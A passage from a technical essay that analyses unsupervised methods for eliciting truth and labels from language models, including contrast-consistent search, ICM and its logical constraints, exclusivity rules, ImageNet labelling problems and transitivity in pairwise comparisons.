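So on a small training set, restricting CCS to linear probes rules out almost no labellings, and the result depends on which directions are easy to find. There is good evidence that CCS doesn't settle on an arbitrary labelling. A probe trained on arbitrary answers should do no better than chance on new questions, yet Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across their datasets. Training on a single contrast pair sometimes worked too. This suggests that the models had a prominent direction related to truth, at least on these tasks, and that CCS often found it.

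Normalisation also works best when "Yes" and "No" are right about equally often, as they were in those datasets. Suppose that, along some direction, a true statement has the value +1 and a false one −1. The difference between the members of a pair is then +2 if the answer is "Yes" and −2 if it is "No". If 90% of the answers are "Yes", the average difference is 1.6, and subtracting it leaves +0.4 for the "Yes" questions and −3.6 for the others. The signs are still right, but the "Yes" questions lie close to the boundary, where a little noise can flip their signs. If every answer is "Yes", normalisation reduces every difference along this direction to zero, which removes the information about truth.

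### How a distractor survives normalisation

One distractor was a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", inserted at the end of each film review prompt. Both members of a contrast pair ended in the same word, and some CCS probes learned to sort the reviews by that word. Readers of the paper were puzzled about how training could arrive at such a probe, because a probe that detects "Banana" gives the same output for x⁺ and x⁻, and if both outputs are 1, the consistency loss is 1, its maximum.

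The answer is that it arrives at a different probe, the one in the first theorem. This probe combines the random word with the answer word, which for film reviews is "positive" or "negative":

| Answer word | Random word | Probe output |
|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

The output is 1 if the answer word is "negative" or the random word is "Banana", but not both. This is an exclusive-or (XOR). The outputs for each pair add up to 1, so the loss is zero. The final answer is "positive" for every review with "Banana" and "negative" for every review with "Shed".

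Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it removes only what differs on average between the "positive" and "negative" statements. Half the statements in each group end in "Banana", so the exclusive-or averages one half in both groups, and subtracting the averages leaves it intact.

Stronger normalisation wouldn't obviously help, because truth also depends on the review and the answer word together. A statement that a review is negative is true if the review is negative and false otherwise, so its truth depends on whether the answer word matches the review. A procedure that removed all information about how the two combine would remove truth as well.

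A linear probe can read an exclusive-or only if the model represents it along a separate direction, since no weighted sum of the two original features reproduces it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a blog post from January 2024, found that linear probes could recover many combinations with no apparent use. This had seemed unlikely, because a model has no obvious reason to represent a combination such as "negative" with "Banana". The discussion beneath the post offers two explanations. Models may compute many combinations early on in case later layers need them, or the combinations may be side effects of one feature being represented slightly differently when another is present.

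*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) uses statements that a city is, or is not, in a certain country. In the activations of Llama 2, one direction separated statements with "not" from those without, another separated them by whether the city really is in the country, and a third separated true statements from false ones. The third distinction is the exclusive-or of the other two, and it is clearly useful.

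Pointless combinations are probably much less prominent than useful ones, which would explain why CCS still often finds truth. In the "Banana" experiment, the inserted word was unusually clean and prominent, so its combination with the answer word was too.

### How much the consistency loss contributes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the difference vectors uᵢ, it provides an alternative to CCS that needs neither a consistency loss nor a confidence loss. Burns and colleagues tried this and got 70.1% accuracy, only about a point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

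Fry and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the direction, on five datasets. One was a loss of their own, which places a weight λ between 0 and 1 on two quantities:

(λ − 1) · (mean of (θ · uᵢ)²) + λ · (mean of (θ · vᵢ)²)

Here θ has length 1, and vᵢ is the sum φ(xᵢ⁺) + φ(xᵢ⁻). The first term favours directions that separate the two members of a pair, and the second favours directions that place them symmetrically around zero, as consistency requires. At λ = 0 only separation matters and the loss reduces to PCA, while at λ = 1 only consistency matters.

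| How the direction was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training | 86.7% |
| Separation and consistency, λ tuned for accuracy | 75.6% |
| PCA | 73.1% |
| Separation and consistency, λ tuned to resemble CCS | 71.8% |
| CCS | 71.1% |
| Random direction | 63.9% |

PCA does slightly better than CCS here, and CCS closes only about a third of the gap between a random direction and a supervised one. The 75.6% result suggests that a better balance between separation and consistency is possible, but Fry and colleagues needed correct labels to tune λ.

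They also recommend no longer treating CCS outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident outputs but was 52.3% accurate, while a probe on its decoder gave outputs close to 0.5 but was 97.8% accurate.

Schouten and Bloem tested the two losses directly by removing one at a time on five datasets where CCS works well. With both losses, accuracy averaged about 96%. It fell to about 94% without the consistency loss and to about 65% without the confidence loss. They explain that the confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and truth is often among these because the data consist of contrast pairs. The consistency loss alone is easy to satisfy with a direction along which the activations hardly vary. All outputs are then close to 0.5, so the two outputs for each pair add up to about 1 even though they don't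 separate true statements from false ones.

Consistency may still be useful, because those tests used activations at the answer word, where the contrast is strongest. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop after it, PCA fell to chance on some datasets while CCS did not. On the statements about cities, PCA was 51% accurate and CCS 98%. The first principal component apparently captured something other than truth, while the second was 97% accurate. They propose looking for directions along which the members of a pair nearly cancel, relative to how much the activations vary. This method matches CCS where CCS is reliable, and it doesn't depend on a random starting point.

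Negation helps all of these methods mainly through the data. Writing each question twice and subtracting one version from the other cancels most of what the two share, and PCA benefits from this as much as CCS does. Requiring the two probabilities to add up to 1 helps further only when the largest remaining difference isn't between true and false.

### Which side is true

Even a perfect direction does not determine which of its two sides means "Yes". Replacing θ with −θ and b with −b swaps every "Yes" and "No", and the symmetric version of the loss is the same for both labellings. The original version can differ slightly between them, but only because of its downward bias, which has nothing to do with truth.

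Published evaluations use the correct labels to choose the sign. Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy both ways and report the higher figure, as do Farquhar and colleagues, Fry and colleagues and the ICM paper. This is a fair test of whether a direction separates true from false, but a method that needs the answers to choose its sign isn't fully unsupervised.

The practice also raises the scores of bad probes. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so random directions would average exactly 50% if the sign were left to chance. The 63.9% in the comparison above depends on choosing the better sign. The effect is smaller when the answers are coin flips: the better of the two signs would average about 51% on Alpaca's 933 test examples. The ICM paper also selects the layer that gives CCS its highest accuracy, which raises the figure for guessing further. The 53% that CCS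 scored on Alpaca is therefore hardly distinguishable from chance.

The missing information is a single bit, which a few trusted labels can supply. If a probe in its correct orientation agrees with the truth 71% of the time, one labelled question gives the right sign 71% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven gives it about 93% of the time. Burns and colleagues also suggest using conjunctions of statements to fix the sign without labels.

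### When "Yes" and "No" are not opposites

The negation constraint is safe if the second statement is true exactly when the first is false. Burns and colleagues limit their argument to "clear-cut" questions for this reason. In three common cases, two statements look like negations of each other but aren't.

**The question presupposes something false.** If a factory's tanks never leaked, "Yes" is a false answer to "Has the factory repaired its leaking tank?" "No" is also false, because it suggests that a tank is still leaking. Both statements should therefore be labelled False, but the constraint forces one of them to be True. Wording the second statement as "It is not the case that the factory has repaired a leaking tank" solves the problem, because this is true if there was no leak. Schouten and colleagues use a similar format, in which a quoted statement "is correct" or "is incorrect".

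**The statement is vague.** "Is 25 minutes a long commute?" has no definite answer. A sensible probe might output 0.5 for both "Yes" and "No", and the consistency loss is then zero because the two add up to 1. But the confidence loss penalises this output and pushes the probe towards a firm answer that the facts don't support. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. The only options are to leave such questions out or to state a threshold.

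**The two answers may not cover every case.** Many datasets replace "Yes" and "No" with other labels, such as "positive" and "negative". A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot is not simply one or the other. Burns and colleagues note that their method technically needs only two mutually exclusive answers, but such answers can both be wrong, and the method also needs one of them to be right.

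Benchmarks can hide this last problem. DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, has 14 topics, and its contrast pairs ask which of two topics fits a text. Farquhar and colleagues, following Burns and colleagues, pair the correct topic with a random wrong one. Exactly one answer is then right, but only because whoever built the pair knew the correct topic. For an unlabelled text with two topics drawn at random, neither is right 12 times in 14. Asking "Is this text about a company?" avoids the problem, because "Yes" and "No" cover every topic. (Ties leave a similar gap in comparisons.)

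A few bad pairs probably won't change the direction CCS finds much, because the loss is averaged over all pairs. But the prediction rule labels exactly one member of each pair True, so a pair with two false members will always get one wrong label.

Even pairs that are exact opposites can cause problems if the model doesn't represent them as opposites. Levinstein and Herrmann (cited by Schouten and colleagues) found that truth probes, including CCS, failed on negated versions of their datasets even after training on negated statements. This is a reason to prefer adding an answer word rather than inserting "not" in the middle of a sentence.

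The two members of a pair may also differ in more than truth. COPA is a dataset of questions about cause and effect, such as whether guests are more likely to have gone hungry or been gracious after their host served dinner. Exactly one answer is sensible, so the constraint holds. But one outcome is often unpleasant and the other pleasant, and Schouten and Bloem found that the most contrast-consistent direction in Llama 2's activations tracked this difference in sentiment. The second-ranked direction seems to have tracked truth, with 70% accuracy, while CCS averaged 59%. Their method ranks all directions by contrast consistency, so it can be used to check the pairs without labels. If one direction scores far above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature, though it need not be truth. If several score about equally, CCS may find any of them.

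## Exclusive answers: at most one true, or exactly one

A contrast pair has only two answers, but many questions come with more. A dataset might contain four solutions to one arithmetic problem, each as a separate example to label True or False. If the answers exclude each other, we can require either that at most one is True, which allows all of them to be False, or that exactly one is. The choice matters even though the difference in bits is small.

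### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model judges four candidate answers to a question separately, and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of being right. Labelling every answer above 0.5 as True would label both A and B True. If the answers exclude each other, at least one of those two labels is wrong.

To apply a constraint, we can first treat the four judgements as independent, so the probability of a labelling is a product of four numbers. For "only A is True", the product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.173. We then discard the labellings that break the constraint and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

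| Answers labelled True | No constraint | At most one | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 17.3% | 72.5% | 78.8% |
| Only B | 2.9% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Only C | 1.3% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Only D | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| None | 1.9% | 8.1% | 0 |

The other ten labellings share the remaining 50.2% in the first column, and both constraints exclude them.

Here both constraints select "only A". They give different results when the model assigns every answer a probability below 0.5. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the most probable labelling under "at most one" is that none is True (41%, against 27% for "only A"). Under "exactly one" it is "only A", with 46%. In general, "exactly one" always makes the most probable answer True, while "at most one" does so only if that answer's probability is above 0.5.

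Going back to the first set of probabilities, the number of wrong labels depends on which answers are really right:

| Answers that are right | Errors with separate thresholds (A and B True) | Errors with either constraint (only A True) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 2 |
| Only C or only D | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the constraint is correct but makes the result worse, because it forces a choice between A and B and the model scores the wrong one higher. In the fourth row, the constraint itself is wrong.

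### Equivalent answers and missing answers

The fourth row can occur in arithmetic. Suppose A is "1/2" and B is "0.5". A program that compares text would treat them as mutually exclusive because the strings differ. If both answers are correct, either constraint would then force a wrong label onto at least one of them.

The remedy is to group equivalent answers before applying the exclusivity constraint, and to require the same label within each group. If two of four answers are equivalent, there are three distinct answers, so "at most one" allows four labellings instead of five. The constraint becomes more informative (2 bits instead of 1.68) and no longer excludes the correct labelling. Grouping is easy for numbers but harder for text, where "the United States" and "America" may or may not mean the same thing.

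If every candidate is wrong, only "at most one" allows the correct labelling, which marks them all false. The safe choice therefore depends on where the candidates came from. A multiple-choice exam includes a right answer, so "exactly one" is safe, but a few attempts by a language model at a hard problem may all be wrong. Even under "at most one", a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 will still choose that answer.

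Adding a fifth example, "None of these four answers is right", makes it possible to use "exactly one" without assuming that the list contains a right answer. If the four answers exclude each other, exactly one of the five examples is always True. The five possibilities are the same as under "at most one", but none of them labels all five examples False. The constraint still has a trivial solution, which labels the added example True and the other four False for every question.

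### ICM's rule on GSM8K

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives ICM's constraint for both GSM8K and TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". This is an "at most one" constraint, and it is correct on GSM8K for solutions that end in different numbers.

But "at most one" blocks only the all-True labelling. The all-False labelling produces no conflicts, even though the paper describes logical consistency in general as blocking constant labellings.

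In the earlier invented example of 50 pairs, the correct labelling won only because the constant one had 50 conflicts, and it had those conflicts because exactly one member of each pair had to be True. Under "at most one", neither the all-False labelling nor the correct one has any conflicts. If all-False is as predictable as the constant labelling in that example, it scores −1.5α and the correct labelling scores −32α, so all-False wins for every positive α.

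ICM does well on GSM8K, so its search evidently doesn't end with every answer labelled False. This is probably because it starts from random labels, which are usually mixed, and adds to them one example at a time, so it never compares its current labels with the all-False labelling.

Whether a rule holds also depends on what True means. In GSM8K, the golden labels take into account the reasoning as well as the final number, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, checked the intermediate steps of each solution. This doesn't affect "at most one", but it does affect Shrivastava and colleagues' second rule, that two solutions with the same final number must get the same label. If one solution reaches the right number by sound steps and another by two mistakes that cancel out, the golden labels are True and False, so giving both solutions the same label makes one of them wrong. Such cases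 are probably uncommon in grade-school problems, but they would matter more in a task such as checking proofs, where many bad arguments reach the right conclusion.

Some versions of the dataset would support "exactly one". Canavan and colleagues filtered the solutions so that each question has one correct and one incorrect solution. The constraint would hold for every question in their version, but, as with the DBpedia topics, only because they used the answer key to choose the pairs. For two solutions with different answers, "at most one" allows three labellings and "exactly one" allows two, so the stronger constraint provides 0.58 bits more information.

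### Many true answers on TruthfulQA

The rule is wrong for some TruthfulQA questions, including the ICM paper's sample from the dataset. The question is "What are some cities that get less rainfall than Boston?", and the answer to be judged is that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. "Phoenix and Las Vegas" would be just as true, because the question only asks for examples.

If t of the answers to a question are true, labelling at most one of them True produces at least t − 1 errors. Even a perfect model would make these errors, because the constraint excludes the correct labelling. Questions that ask for "some", "an example" or "a reason" will usually have this problem, as will questions whose true answers differ only in detail, such as "nothing happens" and "nothing happens, apart from a little noise".

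This doesn't seem to have affected the experiments, because they used a different constraint. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, both their experiments and the original ones grouped TruthfulQA answers by their true labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their labels in the answer key matched, and opposite labels if they differed. Fabien Roger co-wrote both papers, so this account comes partly from the team that developed ICM.

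A constraint built in this way is never wrong, but it gives the search information that an unsupervised method isn't supposed to have.

### How much the constraint reveals

Suppose a question has k answers, some true and some false. Only two labellings satisfy the constraint, the correct one and the one with every label flipped. The constraint therefore reduces 2ᵏ possibilities to two, which provides k − 1 of the k bits in a complete answer key. The count is the same if all k answers are true or all are false, since only the two constant labellings then satisfy the constraint.

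With seven answers, the constraint supplies six of the seven bits. The model has to supply only the last bit, which determines which of the two groups is the true one.

This can make a mediocre model look good. For example, a model that labels seven answers separately might get each one right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Given how the answers are grouped, it can instead choose whichever of the two possible labellings agrees with more of its seven judgements. That choice is correct 87% of the time, and every label for the question is then correct. Average accuracy therefore rises to 87% without any added knowledge of the subject. In practice, errors on the same question tend to be correlated, so the gain could well be smaller.

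Shrivastava and colleagues illustrate the leak with a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. Four of the responses are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the answer key gives all four the same label. London, Rome and Moscow are easy to reject because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is much harder to reject because it is very large and isn't a capital. The benchmark presumably counts it as wrong because Istanbul is larger. Under the constraint, a model that rejects London must also reject Saint Petersburg, so it gets the hard case right without knowing anything about that city. No logical relation between the two statements justifies this, since London being wrong is no evidence that Saint Petersburg is wrong.

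The constraint also helps because the four responses contradict each other, so a prompt that labels all of them True is improbable under a language model. This lowers the mutual predictability of the all-True labelling. The only alternative is to label them all False, which is correct.

Some of ICM's results fit the idea that the leak helped. After fine-tuning, its labels beat GPT-4o's by 1.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on Alpaca, but by 9.0 on TruthfulQA, the only one of the three datasets where the constraint used the answer key. This evidence is only suggestive, because TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions and GPT-4o may have labelled more of them as true.

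The best evidence of the leak's effect is the earlier experiment, in which ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without the constraint, and so without the leak. The leak therefore can't explain most of ICM's accuracy on this benchmark. The result also slightly strengthens the paper's claim that mutual predictability matters most, since even a constraint containing most of the answer key improved accuracy only moderately. The result without the constraint is a fairer estimate of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA without labels than the 90.9% in the main comparison.

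The same experiment can't show whether "at most one" is useful on TruthfulQA, because the researchers removed a different constraint. A search that imposed "at most one" might do worse than one with no constraint, because of questions like the one about Boston. According to the paper, removing consistency often leaves ICM's best runs as good as before but makes results more variable, so a single successful run without constraints wouldn't show that they are unnecessary.

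### Rebuilding ICM from simple parts

Shrivastava and colleagues built their simpler algorithms from four parts of ICM: examples with random labels in the prompt, bootstrapping, bootstrapping only on confident predictions, and logical consistency.

The simplest method with a logical constraint works as follows on GSM8K:

1. The model scores every candidate solution without seeing any labelled examples. A score above zero means that it finds True more likely than False.
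2. For each question, the method takes the solution with the highest score. If that score is above zero, this solution and any others with the same final number become True, and the rest become False.
3. If no score is above zero, all the solutions become False.

This is the "at most one" constraint applied to groups of equivalent answers. In Alpaca, each pair of examples contains opposite claims about which reply is better, and the method labels the higher-scoring claim True and the other False.

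The researchers labelled 512 examples in this way, fine-tuned the model on them, used the updated model to label the next 512, and repeated this for three passes through the training set. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the result nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels. This is remarkable because the method uses no bootstrapped prompts or search, and the ICM paper reports that the untrained models were close to guessing on both tasks.

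A likely reason is that the constraint replaces an absolute judgement with a comparison between answers. A model may score nearly every answer as True and still score correct answers slightly higher than incorrect ones. Applying a threshold to each answer separately would label nearly all of them True, whereas the constraint keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each question.

The method didn't come close to matching golden labels on TruthfulQA, even though its constraint there contained most of the answer key. For each question, the constraint leaves the model to decide only which of two groups of answers is true, and the method bases that decision on the single answer with the highest score. If that answer is a popular misconception, the method labels all the false answers True and all the true ones False. The constraint therefore magnifies the model's mistakes as well as its knowledge,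 and helps only if the model is right more often than not about the answers it is surest of.

Each round of bootstrapping brought TruthfulQA accuracy closer to what golden examples in the prompt achieve. On GSM8K, bootstrapping took at least two rounds to make much difference. Restricting the prompt to the 64 most confident True predictions and the 64 most confident False ones improved TruthfulQA accuracy after one round, but had little advantage over ordinary bootstrapping after further rounds. Combining bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83% to 100% of the gain from using many golden examples in the prompt.

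The simple methods can use a constraint between rival answers only when there are several answers to compare. A training set can include as many sampled solutions as needed, but a user may ask for a judgement on a single answer. The researchers therefore enforced consistency on the training labels but not on the test predictions.

They could not reproduce ICM's results and had to use the published figures, so their comparison with ICM is less exact than it looks. Besides the collapse on Alpaca, label accuracy on a second task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. They confirmed with the ICM team that their settings matched the originals. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would have given better results, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

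They did find one fault in the original setup, where the prompts ended in a space. This is unusual in input to Llama models, because their tokens normally include the space before a word. After a prompt such as "The capital of France is" with a trailing space, the model tends to continue with a number. Removing the space improved accuracy, particularly with random examples in the prompt. The published ICM figures may therefore be somewhat too low, and the part of the simple methods' advantage that comes from removing the space is not due to their design.

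The failure to reproduce ICM was a collapse on Alpaca, where every pair had a constraint. It doesn't show that the original results were wrong. Wen and colleagues released their code, and one of them independently got similar results with a different model and different code. But if a second group using the same code and settings sees collapse on a 256-example batch, the method is more fragile than the published averages suggest, and the constraints don't reliably prevent collapse.

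### When several categories apply at once

Computer vision had this problem long before language models did. The usual image classifier applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and so treats the categories as exclusive. A classifier can instead make a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, which allows it to label the same animal as both a dog and a cat.

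Deng, Ding and colleagues argued in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs* (2014) that both describe poorly how words apply to things. A husky is always a dog and may or may not be a puppy, so "husky", "dog" and "puppy" can all apply to the same animal. They proposed stating, for every pair of categories, whether one excludes the other, one includes the other, or they overlap freely. Their model gives zero probability to any combination of labels that breaks a stated relation and rescales the rest, as in the four-answer example above.

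For "cat", "dog", "husky" and "puppy" (meaning a young dog), six of the sixteen labellings are possible: none, cat, dog, dog and husky, dog and puppy, or all three dog categories. A husky puppy belongs to three of the four categories, so requiring "at most one" or "exactly one" to be true would make at least two of its labels wrong.

Deng and colleagues also conclude that including a "none of the above" case makes no practical difference to a softmax classifier. But their classifier learns from images with known labels, so its training does not reward answering "none" every time, whereas a search without labels may strongly reward it.

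Some relations between categories are matters of degree. *Probabilistic Label Relation Graphs with Ising Models* (2015) gives the example of an antelope, which is somewhat furry but less so than a grizzly bear. Replacing strict relations with probabilistic ones improved classification further.

The most famous "exactly one" dataset is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories that researchers have used to measure progress in image recognition since 2012. Its designers chose categories that were meant to be mutually exclusive, and each photograph has one label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) explains that the designers searched the internet for images of each category, then asked people whether that category was present in each image, but not whether any others were.

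The constraint fails in three ways, and each corresponds to one of the four answers above. A photograph may show several things, such as a desk with a monitor and a keyboard. Two categories may name the same thing, like "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook". A photograph may also contain nothing from the list. When Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 test images, 3,163 ended up with none.

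Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same images from scratch, using trained annotators with help from AI models. They found several valid categories in 33.3% of the images and none in 3.8%. "Exactly one" is therefore right for about 63% of the images and "at most one" for about 67%. Switching to "at most one" would fix only the 3.8%, since the main problem is that the categories aren't mutually exclusive.

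The 33.3% figure depends on which objects count as being in the picture. Earlier relabellings put the share of images with several labels between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they settled on objects that stand out at first glance.

Forcing one label where several are valid can also train a model to reproduce arbitrary choices among them. In most photographs labelled "desktop computer", a monitor, a keyboard and a desk are also visible. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier which picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label only about 30% of the time. Leading models matched it 71% of the time because they had learned which valid label ImageNet's collection process tended to record. A labelling search that wrongly allowed only one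 true answer would face the same arbitrary choice, and would pick whichever true answer was most natural for the model.

One way to repair such a dataset is to change the examples to fit the constraint. Volkov and colleagues cropped the photographs to produce 38,628 images with exactly one annotated object in each. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because one object can belong to two categories, as a woollen cardigan does. For text, the equivalent is to reword the question. "What are some cities that get less rainfall than Boston?" has many right answers, but it can be changed to "Which of these cities gets the least rainfall?", which has only one, barring ties.

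### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies ICM to moral judgements, where it is harder to know which answers exclude each other. It uses three datasets. Norm Bank contains everyday judgements from the public, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ETHICS contains scenarios grouped by moral theory. The third combines 38 human rights with 213 social groups in statements such as "women should have the right to equal pay".

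ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate on Norm Bank with all four models tested, and were more accurate than labels obtained by prompting the corresponding chatbots. On everyday moral judgements from ETHICS, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% with one of the models, Mistral 7B.

Logical constraints probably contributed little to this. The paper's description of ICM gives only one example of a constraint, that "A better than B" and "B better than A" cannot both hold. Most of the data consists of single claims, to which this rule cannot apply. The only comparisons are the 1,024 examples (about 7% of 14,214) from the utilitarian part of ETHICS, where the task is to judge which of two events is more pleasant. Even there, the rule applies to a comparison only if the data also includes its reverse.

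Norm Bank includes pairs of logically related statements, but the study used a random sample of 2,024 from about 1.7 million judgements. Even if every judgement belonged to a pair, the sample would contain only about one complete pair. If the pool were only 200,000 judgements, it would contain about ten. The Norm Bank result is therefore best read as evidence about mutual predictability, with almost no contribution from logic.

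ICM's other rule, that two different answers cannot both be True, would have been a poor choice. One part of ETHICS asks whether a response is a reasonable excuse. Someone who should be preparing for a meeting might reply that the meeting has been cancelled, or that a colleague has taken over the preparation. Both excuses are reasonable, just as more than one city can be drier than Boston. The same goes for justifications, since a person may have several good reasons for expecting something.

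Competing claims can often both be false, in which case the right constraint is "at most one true". For example, "quitting without notice is polite" and "quitting without notice is rude" can't both be true, but in some workplaces neither is.

The human rights dataset would allow a constraint that isn't in the study, which is that a statement about a right must get the same label for every group. This would leave one free choice for each of the 38 rights, however many groups there are. The constraint makes sense for statements about which rights people *should* have. It is less safe for the other half of the evaluation, which uses statements about the present, such as that a group has the right to leave its country. If these statements refer to the law in force, the answers differ between groups, and the constraint would hide inequality that a reader might want to know about.

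All of this assumes that a moral claim is either True or False. Norm Bank records what its participants thought, and ETHICS excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed too much, so both avoid the hardest cases. Canavan and colleagues instead mixed liberal and conservative political statements with GSM8K solutions, and counted a method as successful if it gave the political statements scores in the middle of the range. By that standard, both exclusivity constraints are too strict for a pair such as "taxes should rise" and "taxes should fall". "Exactly one" requires accepting one of them, and "at most one" also allows rejecting both, but neither allows leaving both undecided.

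## Comparisons: asymmetry and transitivity

Many labelling tasks involve judging which of two items is better. Each example is a claim such as "reply A is better than reply B", and swapping the replies gives a second claim about the same pair. Asymmetry forbids labelling both claims True. Transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

### Asymmetry and ties

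ICM uses asymmetry on Alpaca, where each claim is that one reply is more helpful and harmless than the other. It also uses asymmetry on pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, where each claim is that a particular post is the man's.

Wen and colleagues state the rule as "not both True", but their example about lying and unit tests uses the stronger "exactly one True", which also rules out ties.

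The stronger "exactly one" rule is correct for the blog posts only because whoever built the pairs knew who wrote each post. It is less safe for Alpaca, because if two replies are equally good, neither is better and both claims are False. Taken literally, the claims are also both False if one reply is more helpful and the other more harmless. The test labels come from a majority vote among four people, which can end in a two-two tie, and would do so three times in eight if all four were guessing. The rule gives every tied pair one wrong label.

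Some pairs have no winner even though they aren't tied. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) used language models to judge which of two software licences is more permissive. Two licences can be incomparable because each allows something the other forbids. The models readily called licences incomparable when they had that option from the start, so the researchers made them give a verdict first. The best-fitting ranking contradicted only 8 of the 3,757 forced verdicts on which three models agreed. A close fit to a ranking is therefore poor evidence that every pair has a winner.

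As with rival answers, one remedy is to add a "neither" claim and require exactly one of the three claims to be True, but models may use the extra option badly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that letting a language model declare ties made its verdicts less transitive and more dependent on which reply came first.

Despite its problems with ties, asymmetry usually keeps ICM from collapsing to a constant labelling on Alpaca. The order in which ICM labels examples may help explain why it works so well. The search strongly favours unlabelled examples that share a constraint with a labelled one, for instance by making them 100 times more likely to be chosen next, so soon after labelling a claim, it gives the reverse claim the opposite label. This keeps the labels in the prompt about half True and half False, so the model can't predict the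 next label just from which one is more common. A "not both True" constraint wouldn't prevent a constant labelling, because it allows every claim to be False.

Even the stronger rule allows some very simple labellings. Suppose the two claims in each pair are "reply A is better than reply B" and "reply B is better than reply A". Labelling the first claim True and the second False in every pair satisfies asymmetry, and a model could predict these labels almost perfectly from the wording alone. Keeping the wording fixed and swapping the replies instead would prevent this.

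Consistent labels can also be inaccurate. Wen and colleagues hired five people to judge the blog posts. Their judgments were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were right on the test pairs. A model fine-tuned on ICM's labels reached 79.7% accuracy, close to the 80.5% reached by fine-tuning on correct labels.

### What transitivity adds

Four items have 12 ordered comparisons, such as "A beats B" and "B beats A", which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible labellings. The effect of asymmetry is easy to count because the comparisons form six opposite pairs that don't overlap. Adding transitivity also rules out any labelling that contains a contradictory chain.

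| Constraints on four items | Surviving labellings | Bits | Does all-False survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 0 | Yes |
| Not both True | 729 | 2.49 | Yes |
| Not both True, plus transitivity | 219 | 4.23 | Yes |
| Exactly one True | 64 | 6 | No |
| Exactly one True, plus transitivity | 24 | 7.42 | No |

The 24 labellings in the last row are the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways to rank four items without ties. Only 75 of the 219 labellings in the third row are rankings with ties. In the others, some items are incomparable, as licences can be. For example, A may beat B while C neither beats nor loses to either.

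Transitivity becomes more useful as the number of items grows. Once each pair has exactly one winner, the labels for three items have 3 bits of uncertainty, and transitivity removes 0.415 of those bits. It removes 1.4 of 6 bits for four items and about 23 of 45 for ten.

ICM does not use transitivity. Alpaca has only two replies to each query, so there is no third reply to complete a chain. ICM's consistency check also covers two examples at a time, and a transitivity rule involves three.

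Transitivity doesn't determine what the items are ranked by. All 24 possible rankings of four replies are transitive, including those by quality, by length and alphabetically. Reversing a ranking also gives a transitive ranking, so the constraint can't distinguish best-first from worst-first. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the extreme case of a judge that shuffles the items and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled order. Its answers are perfectly transitive but carry no information about the items.

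A more realistic worry is that the judge favours longer answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared language models' choices between long answers with human choices. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times and chose the longer answer in 248 of those cases. A judge that always chose the longer answer would satisfy transitivity, except perhaps when two answers were equally long.

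### Contrast-Consistent Ranking

*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extends CCS from yes-or-no questions to rankings in several ways, all of which train a linear probe on a language model's activations without labels.

The simplest method, pairwise comparison, turns every comparison into a question, such as "Is A more positive than B?", answers it with both "Yes" and "No", and applies the original CCS loss. This takes many runs of the model, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. The probe also judges each comparison separately, so its answers can form a cycle.

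The other versions describe each item once, for example "The size of Canada is ___". The probe converts the activations at the blank into a score s between 0 and 1, and the loss compares the scores of different items.

The margin loss for two items is the smaller of max(0, s_A − s_B + m) and max(0, s_B − s_A + m), where the margin m is 0.2. The first term is zero if B scores at least 0.2 higher than A, and the second if A scores at least 0.2 higher than B. No label says which should be higher, so taking the smaller term accepts either order. The loss simplifies to

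max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|)

It therefore only pushes scores apart. At most six scores between 0 and 1 can all be at least 0.2 apart, so lists of more than six items always have some loss.

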